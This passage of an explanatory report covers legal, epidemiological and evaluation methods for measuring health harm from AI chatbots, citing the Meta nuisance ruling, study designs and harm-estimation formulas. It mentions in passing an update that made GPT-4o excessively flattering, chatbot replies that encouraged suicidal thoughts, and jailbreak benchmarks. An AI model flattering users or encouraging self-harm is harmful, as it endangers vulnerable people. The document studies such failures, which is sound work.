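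These fractions are close to the invented chatbot's 23%. A teenager with only these fractions as evidence would lose a private suit, but the state did not need to identify which teenagers made up the 21%. Meta's experts argued that the research had not definitively established that social media causes mental health harm. The judge instead weighed all the evidence together, including Meta's internal research and testimony from doctors and schools. Even leaving the percentages aside, he thought the platforms' design would very probably increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss.

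Ward's fractions describe social media as a whole, so they do not give Meta's own share. The judge found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X shared responsibility, and held that Meta must abate the nuisance "to the extent of its contribution". If some teenagers became depressed only because they used both Instagram and TikTok, the two companies' shares would overlap, as the shares of bad advice and an inherited condition do.

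In August, he ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares this money to funding for an environmental clean-up and the jury's fine to a penalty for past misconduct. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS.

The judgment also cites a 1940 decision in which New Mexico's Supreme Court held that an unskilled person who practised medicine day after day could be a public nuisance, because he endangered a whole community. A state could argue that a careless health chatbot endangers a community in the same way. But nuisance requires an effect on the community at large, and the judge who cited the decision relied on burdens to schools, hospitals and police. The hypothetical chatbot's 600 cases, scattered across a country of 50 million people, might not be enough.

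American states and local governments often used public nuisance claims against opioid companies to avoid the problems of proof in product liability cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), an opinion article by a practising lawyer, predicts that more plaintiffs may try this approach.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Most other states settled with Meta on 26 August 2026, soon after their own trial began. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Meta must pay $12.19 billion of the main sum over ten years, regardless of what other platforms do. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media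 Claims* (2026) explains that the rest depends on other platforms accepting similar terms.

The states had accused Meta of designing features that encouraged compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. To win the data claim, they would have had to prove what data Meta collected and that parents had not consented, but not that any child became ill. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists changes including a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and an independent auditor. The settlement needed court approval. Scientific American reports that Meta denied all wrongdoing, so the settlement amount does not measure proven harm.

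### A fund paid for by a levy

The settlement money goes to the states, and a sick user may never receive any of it. A compensation fund could pay her without a finding of fault. The American vaccine injury fund, created by a 1986 law, is financed by a tax on every dose. If certain injuries begin within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause unless the government shows otherwise. Hilbert reports that roughly 60% of the fund's awards are settlements, which the government makes without deciding whether the vaccine was to blame.

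A chatbot fund would have to decide whom to pay. In the version of the example where all the excess cases were among people who asked about the symptom, 1,000 of those people fell ill. At $100,000 per illness, some possible rules are:

| Payment rule | Annual cost | Levy per user |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment to every ill user | $260 million | $26 |
| Full payment to ill users who asked about the symptom | $100 million | $10 |
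| 23% payment to every ill user | $60 million | $6 |

The middle rule is closest to the vaccine fund. The rule pays for 400 illnesses the chatbot may not have caused, but no victim has to prove that she is among the other 600. It would be harder to administer than the vaccine fund, because health records show who received a dose and when, while a chatbot's answers vary and the illness may take years to appear.

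A flat levy also gives makers little reason to improve their models. If a safer chatbot adds 2 cases per 100,000 users, its maker should pay $2 per user, while the original maker pays $6. Setting these different rates requires a reliable estimate of each model's risk. Hilbert presents funds as a complement to liability for fault.

### Penalties without proof of harm

Under a deception law, a company could owe a very large sum without proof that its product injured anyone. Two companies that mislead the same number of people could pay the same penalty, even if one sells a dangerous chatbot and the other a harmless one. This objection applies less to the nuisance judgment against Meta, because the judge found widespread harm, although it remained unknown which teenagers had suffered it.

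The usual reply is that penalties deter. If every ill user loses in court because her probability of causation is 23%, the chatbot's maker pays nothing for $60 million of harm and has little financial reason to fix its advice. A penalty can give it one without identifying victims. Penalties can also deter before anyone is hurt, which is why police can fine a speeding driver who hits nobody. Lior argues that courts should ask whether a company could foresee the general type of harm, since otherwise AI companies could escape liability by pointing out that nobody can predict exactly how a system will fail.

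This reply justifies punishing risky or deceptive conduct, but not with an unlimited penalty. If a court counted each of the ten million users as a violation and imposed $10,000 for each, the maker would owe $100 billion, more than 1,600 times the cost of the illnesses. At that rate, 6,000 violations would equal that cost. A higher total could make sense if regulators catch only some offenders, but the threat of a $100 billion penalty might lead the maker to stop answering health questions. If its users then turned to the unreliable websites with a risk of 30 per 100,000, another 400 people a year would fall ill.

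## Measuring the risk that AI adds in a population

To base a levy or penalty on how dangerous a chatbot is, regulators or courts must first measure the danger. Our example assumes that the invented chatbot has a relative risk of 1.3. For a real chatbot, investigators would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it. Parikh and colleagues report that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from short trials, questionnaires and searches of patient records, and much of it can't yield a relative risk.

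### Exposure, dose and the missing non-users

The distinction between personal and ambient exposure comes from research on air pollution. Ambient exposure is the amount of pollution in a city's air. Personal exposure is the amount one resident breathes in, which depends on her habits and where she spends her time. Parikh and colleagues apply the distinction to AI because the two kinds of exposure require different studies. Investigators can measure personal exposure by following individuals and recording what they use. Ambient exposure can also affect people who have never used a chatbot, such as someone whose insurer uses AI to decide her claim, so investigators have to study it by comparing places or periods.

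Dose is harder to define for a chatbot than for a pollutant, for which researchers can multiply concentration by duration of exposure. Two teenagers might each spend an hour a day with a chatbot, one doing algebra and the other confiding in a companion character. Parikh and colleagues would therefore record which systems people use, how intensively, for what purpose and how much they depend on those systems. They also warn that harm may not rise steadily with dose, since moderate use could help people and extreme use could hurt them.

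Calculating a relative risk also requires an unexposed group, and people who avoid AI differ from those who use it. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Less educated Americans also tend to have worse health, so simply comparing the health of users and non-users could make AI look protective even if it had no effect on health.

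Non-users are also becoming less common. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that about 1 in 5 young people use chatbots for mental health advice, up from about 1 in 8 a year earlier. If nobody stopped, about 9% of those who were non-users at the start of that year had become users by the end.

### A study of chatbots and teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. Investigators would enrol people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression and measure their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, meaning a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The investigators would also record earlier mental health, social and economic background, social media use and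 friendships, because these could affect both chatbot use and depression.

Friendships are difficult to adjust for because loneliness may lead a teenager to use a chatbot, but spending her evenings with it may also make her lose touch with friends. If investigators adjust for friendships at the end of the year, their estimate leaves out any harm the chatbot did by displacing friends. They can avoid this by adjusting for friendships at the start of the year instead.

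Mood is harder still to account for, because mood and chatbot use can affect each other from month to month. Parikh and colleagues suggest several methods for this, including marginal structural models, which reweight the participants. For each month, investigators estimate how likely a teenager with a given history was to use the chatbot as much as she did, then weight her by one divided by that probability. Teenagers whose use is unusual for their history therefore count for more, such as a cheerful one who uses the chatbot heavily or an unhappy one who barely uses it. In the reweighted group, past mood no longer predicts use. The method can't correct for anything the investigators failed to record, such as a bereavement.

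### How a study can get the wrong answer

The most obvious source of error is that people in distress seek out chatbots. In the following invented example, the chatbot has no effect on depression. Distressed teenagers have a 20% risk of depression, and others have a 5% risk. Half of the distressed teenagers use the chatbot, compared with a quarter of the others.

| | Users | Cases among users | Non-users | Cases among non-users |
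|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Others | 2,000 | 100 | 6,000 | 300 |
| All | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 7,000 | 500 (7.1%) |

Comparing all users with all non-users gives a relative risk of 1.4 and an attributable fraction of 29%, although the chatbot caused none of the harm. Comparing users with non-users within each row gives the correct relative risk of 1, but investigators can do this only if they know who was distressed before using the chatbot.

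Users can also affect non-users. Suppose users of the original health chatbot tell their friends that the early symptom is harmless, and this raises the risk among the country's 40 million non-users from 20 to 22 per 100,000. A study would then compare 26 with 22, find a relative risk of 1.18, and attribute 400 cases to the chatbot. The true number would be 1,400: 600 among users and 800 among non-users. Comparing whole schools or towns where use is common with others where it is rare would detect more of this harm, provided people do not spread the advice from one to another.

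The product may change during the study too. If a chatbot's users fell ill at a yearly rate of 32 per 100,000 through June, and 20 per 100,000 after an update, the average for the year would be 26. That would give a relative risk of 1.3, although the first version had a relative risk of 1.6 and the second added no risk. Investigators need to know which version each person used and when.

Company logs could supply those details, but they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to share data with independent researchers. If researchers could link the logs to health records that also cover non-users, they would have both the dose and a comparison group.

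### How many people each design needs

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses the chatbot, so distressed people end up in both groups about equally. The difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs roughly this many people:

n = 7.85 × [R₁(1 − R₁) + R₀(1 − R₀)] / (R₁ − R₀)²

Here R₁ and R₀ are the risks with and without the chatbot. With a relative risk of 1.3, the formula gives:

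| Outcome | Risk without chatbot | Risk with chatbot | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, such as depression | 10% | 13% | 1,800 |
| Uncommon | 1% | 1.3% | 20,000 |
| The illness in the invented example | 0.020% | 0.026% | 1,000,000 |

A cohort study, which follows people who make their own choices, needs at least as many people as a trial. Several thousand teenagers might be enough for the depression study. Nobody is likely to recruit the two million people needed for a trial of bad medical advice, and an ethics committee would have good reason to forbid such a trial.

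For a rare illness, a case-control study needs far fewer participants. Investigators start with people who already have the illness and compare their past chatbot use with that of similar people who don't. In the example, one fifth of the country uses the chatbot, but users make up 24.5% of the 10,600 people who fall ill. About 1,300 cases and 1,300 healthy controls would be enough to detect this difference. A patient who has just learned that her illness was treatable may try harder than a healthy person to recall bad advice, so investigators should use chat logs where they can. They must still allow for the reasons people chose the chatbot.

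Natural experiments can be larger than any trial. When a company withdraws a model, millions of people lose it on the same day for reasons unrelated to their own health. If the hypothetical chatbot disappeared and its users returned to their baseline risk, the country's yearly cases would fall from 10,600 to 10,000. The yearly count varies by only about 100 by chance, so the fall would be visible in national statistics unless something else changed the rate by a few per cent that year. But if only 1% of the country had used the chatbot, the fall would be 30 cases, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

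### Trials that take a chatbot away or provide one

A randomised trial with a few hundred people can detect a small average change in loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people), and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also met more people face to face, but the trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

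Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the result suggests that a chatbot can affect people's social lives without acting as a companion. In written answers, 7.7% of the 14-day group mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers about loneliness. The study excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the users most at risk.

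The trial also shows why the definition of dose matters. The effect on loneliness was no larger among people who spent more time with AI each day, but it was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which a study that measured only hours per day would have missed.

The trial was far too small and short to provide any evidence about rare illnesses. At the baseline rate in the invented example, investigators would have to repeat it about 200 times to expect a single case.

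Other trials have given people a chatbot instead of removing one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The trial detected no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, but a trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

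Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial of daily chatbot use. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people who used the chatbot more heavily ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot rather than being randomly assigned an amount, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The comparison between heavy and light users therefore has the same weakness as a survey, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

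### Cohorts and surveys

Following people for longer can show whether chatbot use came before a change in health. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who engaged more with chatbots at the second survey reported lower well-being and spent less time with other people. But when the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and current engagement, engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The strongest links were between things measured at the same time, so unhappiness might have led to chatbot use instead of resulting from it.

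The cohort also had no comparison group of people who had never used the product. The 108 people who had stopped using it by the second survey are a poor substitute, because people may stop when they feel better or when they become too ill to continue. 63% of the original participants did not return. If the worst-affected users were the most likely to drop out, the study would understate any harm.

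Surveys taken at a single moment leave the direction of causation even less certain. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) analysed answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. A screening questionnaire put 28% of them at elevated risk of psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality. The 106 who had never used generative AI had about the same average score as those who had. But among users, 22% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group, an odds ratio of 2.56.

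Of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day, 53 (47%) were at elevated risk, compared with 188 (26%) of the 732 who used them less. The ratio of these risks is 1.8, so the attributable fraction formula would assign chatbots 45% of the elevated risk among frequent users. Using the odds ratio of 2.56 in the formula would give 61%, which is too high because an odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk when an outcome is common. Even the 45% figure is meaningful only if frequent use raised the risk. Buck and Maheux stress that their data can't show whether symptoms lead people to chatbots, chatbots worsen symptoms, or something else causes both.

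They also asked about experiences resembling delusions. In the elevated-risk group, 25% agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% in the low-risk group. This shows that people prone to psychosis bring such ideas to chatbots, but not whether the chatbots strengthen them.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. This resembles the invented chatbot's relative risk of 1.3 but, as in the example of the distressed teenagers, the survey could have found the same result even if AI had no effect.

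### When a company changes or withdraws a model

Companies have already created several possible natural experiments. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from chatting with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would first limit them to two hours a day. Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after the ban. Suppose that visits fell by 8 per 100,000 in the younger group and by 2 per 100,000 in the older group. The ban's estimated effect would be a reduction of 6 per 100,000, assuming that visits would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The effect would be hard to detect if few teenagers used the product, or if many lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

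OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model that many users had become attached to, is another candidate. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, and announced that developers would lose access in February 2026. Free users who lost the model could be compared with paying users who got it back. But people who pay to keep a model may be the most attached to it, so the groups are not alike.

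Withdrawing a model can itself also hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which most participants who had lost an AI companion experienced the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. If psychiatric emergencies rose after a withdrawal, the old model might have been protecting its users, or its loss might have distressed them. Either way, the rise would not show how those people would have fared if they had never used the model. The same caution applies to the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which took AI away from people already used to it.

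When updates are released at about the same time, their effects can't be separated by date alone. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and found that most problems began in the second and third quarters of 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and ChatGPT gained a memory across conversations. Either change might have contributed, but the number of users was also growing, and people who choose to report harm are not a random sample.

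Some studies of chatbot updates do not measure health. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares versions of the Character.AI app using public reviews and does not follow individual users. A fall in ratings may show that an update annoyed people, but an update that made the chatbot safer could easily annoy them too.

### What patient records can count

Unlike most surveys, patient records include diagnoses and cover large numbers of people. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. From the matches, they kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 patients,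 or 0.013% of everyone whose notes were searched. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

The researchers judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 people and set off symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among the 17 people whose chatbot use was harmless. Early psychosis may make people more vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them, but the difference may also arise because early psychosis leads people to talk to chatbots for hours, or because doctors question new patients more closely.

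A Danish team had earlier searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. It found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, 11 of them through delusions. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the team's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg" because doctors record only some of them. That is plausible, but doctors would also miss many patients whom chatbots helped. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in such notes over time to growing staff awareness.

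Neither study gives an attributable fraction, which requires knowing the risk among both users and non-users. The records do not show how many of the other patients used chatbots, because nobody asked them systematically. Suppose that half of the Vanderbilt patients were users. Doctors could have written the same 28 notes if psychosis had worsened in 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, a relative risk of 1, or in 1,300 users and 1,000 non-users, a relative risk of 1.3.

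A larger search of the same kind would not fix this, because the definition of a case includes the exposure. Someone who has never used a chatbot can't have psychosis that a chatbot worsened, so the rate among non-users is zero by definition. To compare users with non-users, investigators would have to count every case of worsening psychosis, whatever the doctor thought had caused it. Each of the 28 cases is instead a judgment about specific causation, which depends on a guess about how the patient would have fared without the chatbot.

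The timing of the cases doesn't make the comparison more convincing either. Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the study period fell after that date, so a constant rate would have produced about 16. The growth of chatbot use and doctors' greater awareness could explain the rest. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design can't establish causation.

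In *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, Morrin proposes a similar search of psychiatric records in London, which would also check whether chatbot use appears linked to psychotic symptoms. Bergson and colleagues recommend that doctors routinely ask about AI use. This would make such studies much more informative, because doctors would also record unharmed users and non-users.

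News stories are a worse guide than medical notes to how often harms occur. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles about only 36 cases. More than half of the articles with enough detail to classify concerned a suicide. This reflects what newspapers cover, and the researchers warn that their percentages don't measure risk among users.

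### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate potential suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, that would be about 490,000 and 1,050,000 people, respectively.

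Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. The figures differ by a factor of five, and they would not support each other even if they were identical:

| | Vanderbilt records | OpenAI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Compared with | All mental health patients in the search | All ChatGPT users active that week |
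| Period | More than three years | One week |
| Evidence | Doctors' notes | Users' conversations |

OpenAI's figure would be above zero even if ChatGPT harmed nobody. A man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and tells ChatGPT about his delusions counts towards the 0.07%, but at Vanderbilt he would count only if a doctor had noted that the chatbot had made his illness worse.

The period measured also matters. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and as high as 3.6% if different people did each week. The Danish study shows why a match would mean little. Its 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, the same as OpenAI's weekly figure, but they include people with eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and they were counted over almost three years.

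OpenAI warns that such rare events are difficult to measure and that its figures may change materially. Suppose 400 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 300 of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else, or about 400 people, would flag about 700 in total. That is 0.07% of users, and more than half would be false alarms. A small change to the detector could therefore be mistaken for a change in users' mental health.

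OpenAI gives no matching rate for people who do not use ChatGPT, so even a perfect detector could not show whether ChatGPT adds to the risk. The 0.15% could reflect harm caused by ChatGPT or people in crisis looking for help.

### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

A widely reported estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also lacks a comparison. In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Altman said that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He multiplied the two to get 1,500 people a week who talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves, and added the caveat "assuming this is right".

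Altman's starting figure is about right. Fortune (2025) cites the World Health Organization's total of about 720,000 suicides a year, or 13,800 a week, which would reduce his result from 1,500 to about 1,400. The multiplication is the weaker step because it is valid only if people who die by suicide are as likely to use ChatGPT as everyone else, and users may differ from non-users in age, country and mental health. Altman also guesses that these people "probably talked about it", but the 1,500 would include someone who used ChatGPT only to write a job application.

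The result estimates exposed cases, meaning deaths among people who used ChatGPT, whether or not it contributed. It can't measure excess deaths, because the calculation assumes that users and non-users have the same risk. If 10% of people are users, it assigns them 10% of suicides, which makes the relative risk 1.

Deaths that ChatGPT prevented are missing altogether, since the people it saved are alive and do not appear in the 15,000. The same 1,500 deaths could have arisen in any of these ways:

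| Deaths without ChatGPT | Caused by ChatGPT | Prevented by ChatGPT | Deaths with ChatGPT | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 100 | 0 | 1,500 | 100 |
| 1,700 | 100 | 300 | 1,500 | −200 |

Altman worried that ChatGPT "probably didn't save their lives" and might have been able to give better advice, but he did not say that it had caused the deaths. He was comparing ChatGPT with a better version of itself, while a relative risk for users and non-users compares it with no ChatGPT. In the last row, ChatGPT saves 200 more people than it kills. But if OpenAI could have offered better answers that would have saved another 50 of the 1,500, then 50 more people die each week than would have died with those answers.

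## What harm evaluations should measure and report

Population studies can take years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Decisions about a new model therefore depend mostly on tests that its developer can run in advance. The usual result is the share of answers that someone judged unsafe. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in late 2024 on 222 questions of the kind patients ask. Doctors judged an answer unsafe if part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13% across the chatbots.

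Those chatbots are now out of date, but the measure is still common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standardised tests, and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

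### From an unsafe answer to an injury

Suppose a test finds that the invented chatbot wrongly reassures 3% of the people who describe the early symptom. An evaluator needs four more facts to turn this into a number of illnesses:

1. **How often such conversations occur.** In the version of the example where all the excess cases were among users who asked about the symptom, two million people asked. If each asked once, 60,000 received false reassurance.
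2. **Whether users act on the answer.** Say 45,000 of them put off seeing a doctor.
3. **What they would have done otherwise.** Say 15,000 of these had such mild symptoms that they would have waited anyway. The answer then changed 30,000 decisions.
4. **How bad the result is.** If the delay leads to a serious illness for 2% of those 30,000 people, the false reassurance caused 600 illnesses.

The 3% failure rate corresponds to an added risk of illness of 0.03% for the users who asked. A lower failure rate does not guarantee less harm, because the other factors can change too. A newer model might wrongly reassure only 2% of users but, by being more convincing, change the decisions of 80% of them instead of half. It would change 32,000 decisions and cause 640 illnesses.

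### Failure rate, prevalence and severity

Yu and colleagues propose a formula for getting from a test result to an estimate of harm:

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

Prevalence covers how often people make the relevant kind of request and how often a failure has consequences. It can matter far more than the failure rate. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 19% of requests for harmful sexual content and 15% of requests involving violence or extremism. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content was about 7.5 times as common as violence or extremism. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives an estimated failure on sexual content in 1.15% of all queries and on violence or extremism in 0.12%. This assumes that the model handles real requests as it handled the test prompts.

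The main worked case in the paper estimates what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, might cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

| Factor | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.6% | A benchmark of copyright requests that use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards |
| Share of queries that use a jailbreak | 1% | WildChat |
| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 3,944 lawsuits a year, against about two million takedown notices |
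| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users asking 10 questions each |
| Damages per lawsuit | $31,591 | 202 American court awards |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to roughly a power of ten and get an estimate of about $10,000 a year. The unrounded figures give about $14,000. They offer the estimate as an illustration, not a prediction. They had no data on how many jailbreaks seek copyrighted material, so they used the figure for all jailbreaks.

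The $31,591 severity figure is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. Calculating an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which is much higher because of a few multimillion-dollar awards. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected cost is nearly $180,000 a year. A middle value can also understate the expected harm from injuries, because a few deaths can outweigh thousands of minor harms.

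### Adding a comparator

The formula has no term for what would have happened without the AI. This hardly matters for estimating legal damages, since a company that infringes copyright can owe them even if the user could have found the text elsewhere. But it matters a great deal for estimating illness, because multiplying failures by their consequences in effect compares the chatbot with a perfect version of itself, which no user had as an alternative.

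Added harm requires a subtraction:

added harm = number exposed × (risk with the AI − risk under the comparator) × severity

The failure rate enters through the first risk:

risk with the AI = failure rate × risk after a bad answer + (1 − failure rate) × risk after a good answer

In the example, the risk of illness is 1.02% after a bad answer and 0.02%, the baseline, after a good one. With a 3% failure rate, the overall risk is 0.05%, or 1,000 cases among the two million users who asked. Without AI, these users would have had 400 cases, so the chatbot adds 600. The same chatbot adds 200 cases compared with last year's model and prevents 400 compared with unreliable websites.

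The second equation also accounts for the benefit of good answers. If they persuaded some people to see a doctor and halved the risk to 0.01%, there would be 806 cases instead of 1,000. The chatbot would add 406 cases compared with no AI, but its score on a pass-fail test would not change.

### Safer per conversation, more bad answers

Suppose model A gives a bad answer in 2% of 1 million at-risk conversations, meaning those in which a bad answer could do harm, and model B does so in 1% of 3 million. B is safer per conversation but gives 30,000 bad answers, compared with 20,000 from A.

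Someone choosing a model for a fixed group of users should compare rates of bad answers. If A handled B's 3 million conversations, it would give 60,000 bad answers. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the totals. But B's larger total does not show that its popularity caused harm. If B's extra 2 million users would otherwise have relied on websites that mislead 5% of readers, B gave them 20,000 bad answers instead of 100,000.

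Yu and colleagues found a similar gap between rates and totals when they tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that ChatGPT reached 59% of the relevant teenagers and Claude only 3%. They also estimated each model's burden of potential harm, which combines the number of conversations, the severity of the situation and how far the responses fell short. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. Yu and colleagues stress that this burden is not an estimate of how many people were harmed.

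Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tracked rates and totals over time. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also estimated how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
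| Bad replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad replies as a share of at-risk conversations | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by about two thirds while the rate nearly halved. News reports alone would have given the impression of a much larger increase, since the researchers found two matching entries in a public database of AI incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

With no direct count of these conversations, Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly ChatGPT users discuss suicidal plans and applied it to American users of all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's tests to estimate that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it described as challenging, so the estimates probably overstate the number of bad replies in ordinary use.

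The yearly totals also don't show how the number of bad replies changed within 2025. Based on the researchers' inputs, chatbots gave about 31,000 bad replies a week to 34 million weekly American users in January 2024, and about 29,000 a week to 243 million in December 2025. The total for 2025 was higher because of the first seven months, before the newer models arrived.

Mengesha and colleagues also calculated how errors in their estimates could change the conclusion. Allowing for errors of a factor of two in the counts of bad replies and a factor of 1.5 in the counts of conversations, they found a 59% probability that use rose while the rate of bad replies fell, a 10% probability that the rate rose, and a 32% probability that the changes were too small to classify. They add that a full analysis should subtract any harm that chatbots prevent by displacing other causes of harm.

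### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test may find no failures at all, but this does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

A chatbot that passes 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3% of the time. If two million people asked it about a symptom, that rate would mean 6,000 bad answers. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

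The calculation also assumes that the evaluator picks test questions at random from those that users ask. Testing a thousand rewordings of one question reveals little about how the model answers other questions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe a cheaper way to estimate the chance that a model answers a given request harmfully. They use importance sampling, an established technique for studying rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the copy, and give each harmful answer a weight:

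weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability of the answer from the altered copy

The average weight across all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero, is an estimate of the original model's risk. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of these is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 50 would be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who collected 500 answers from the original model would probably see no harmful ones.

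Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and got similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

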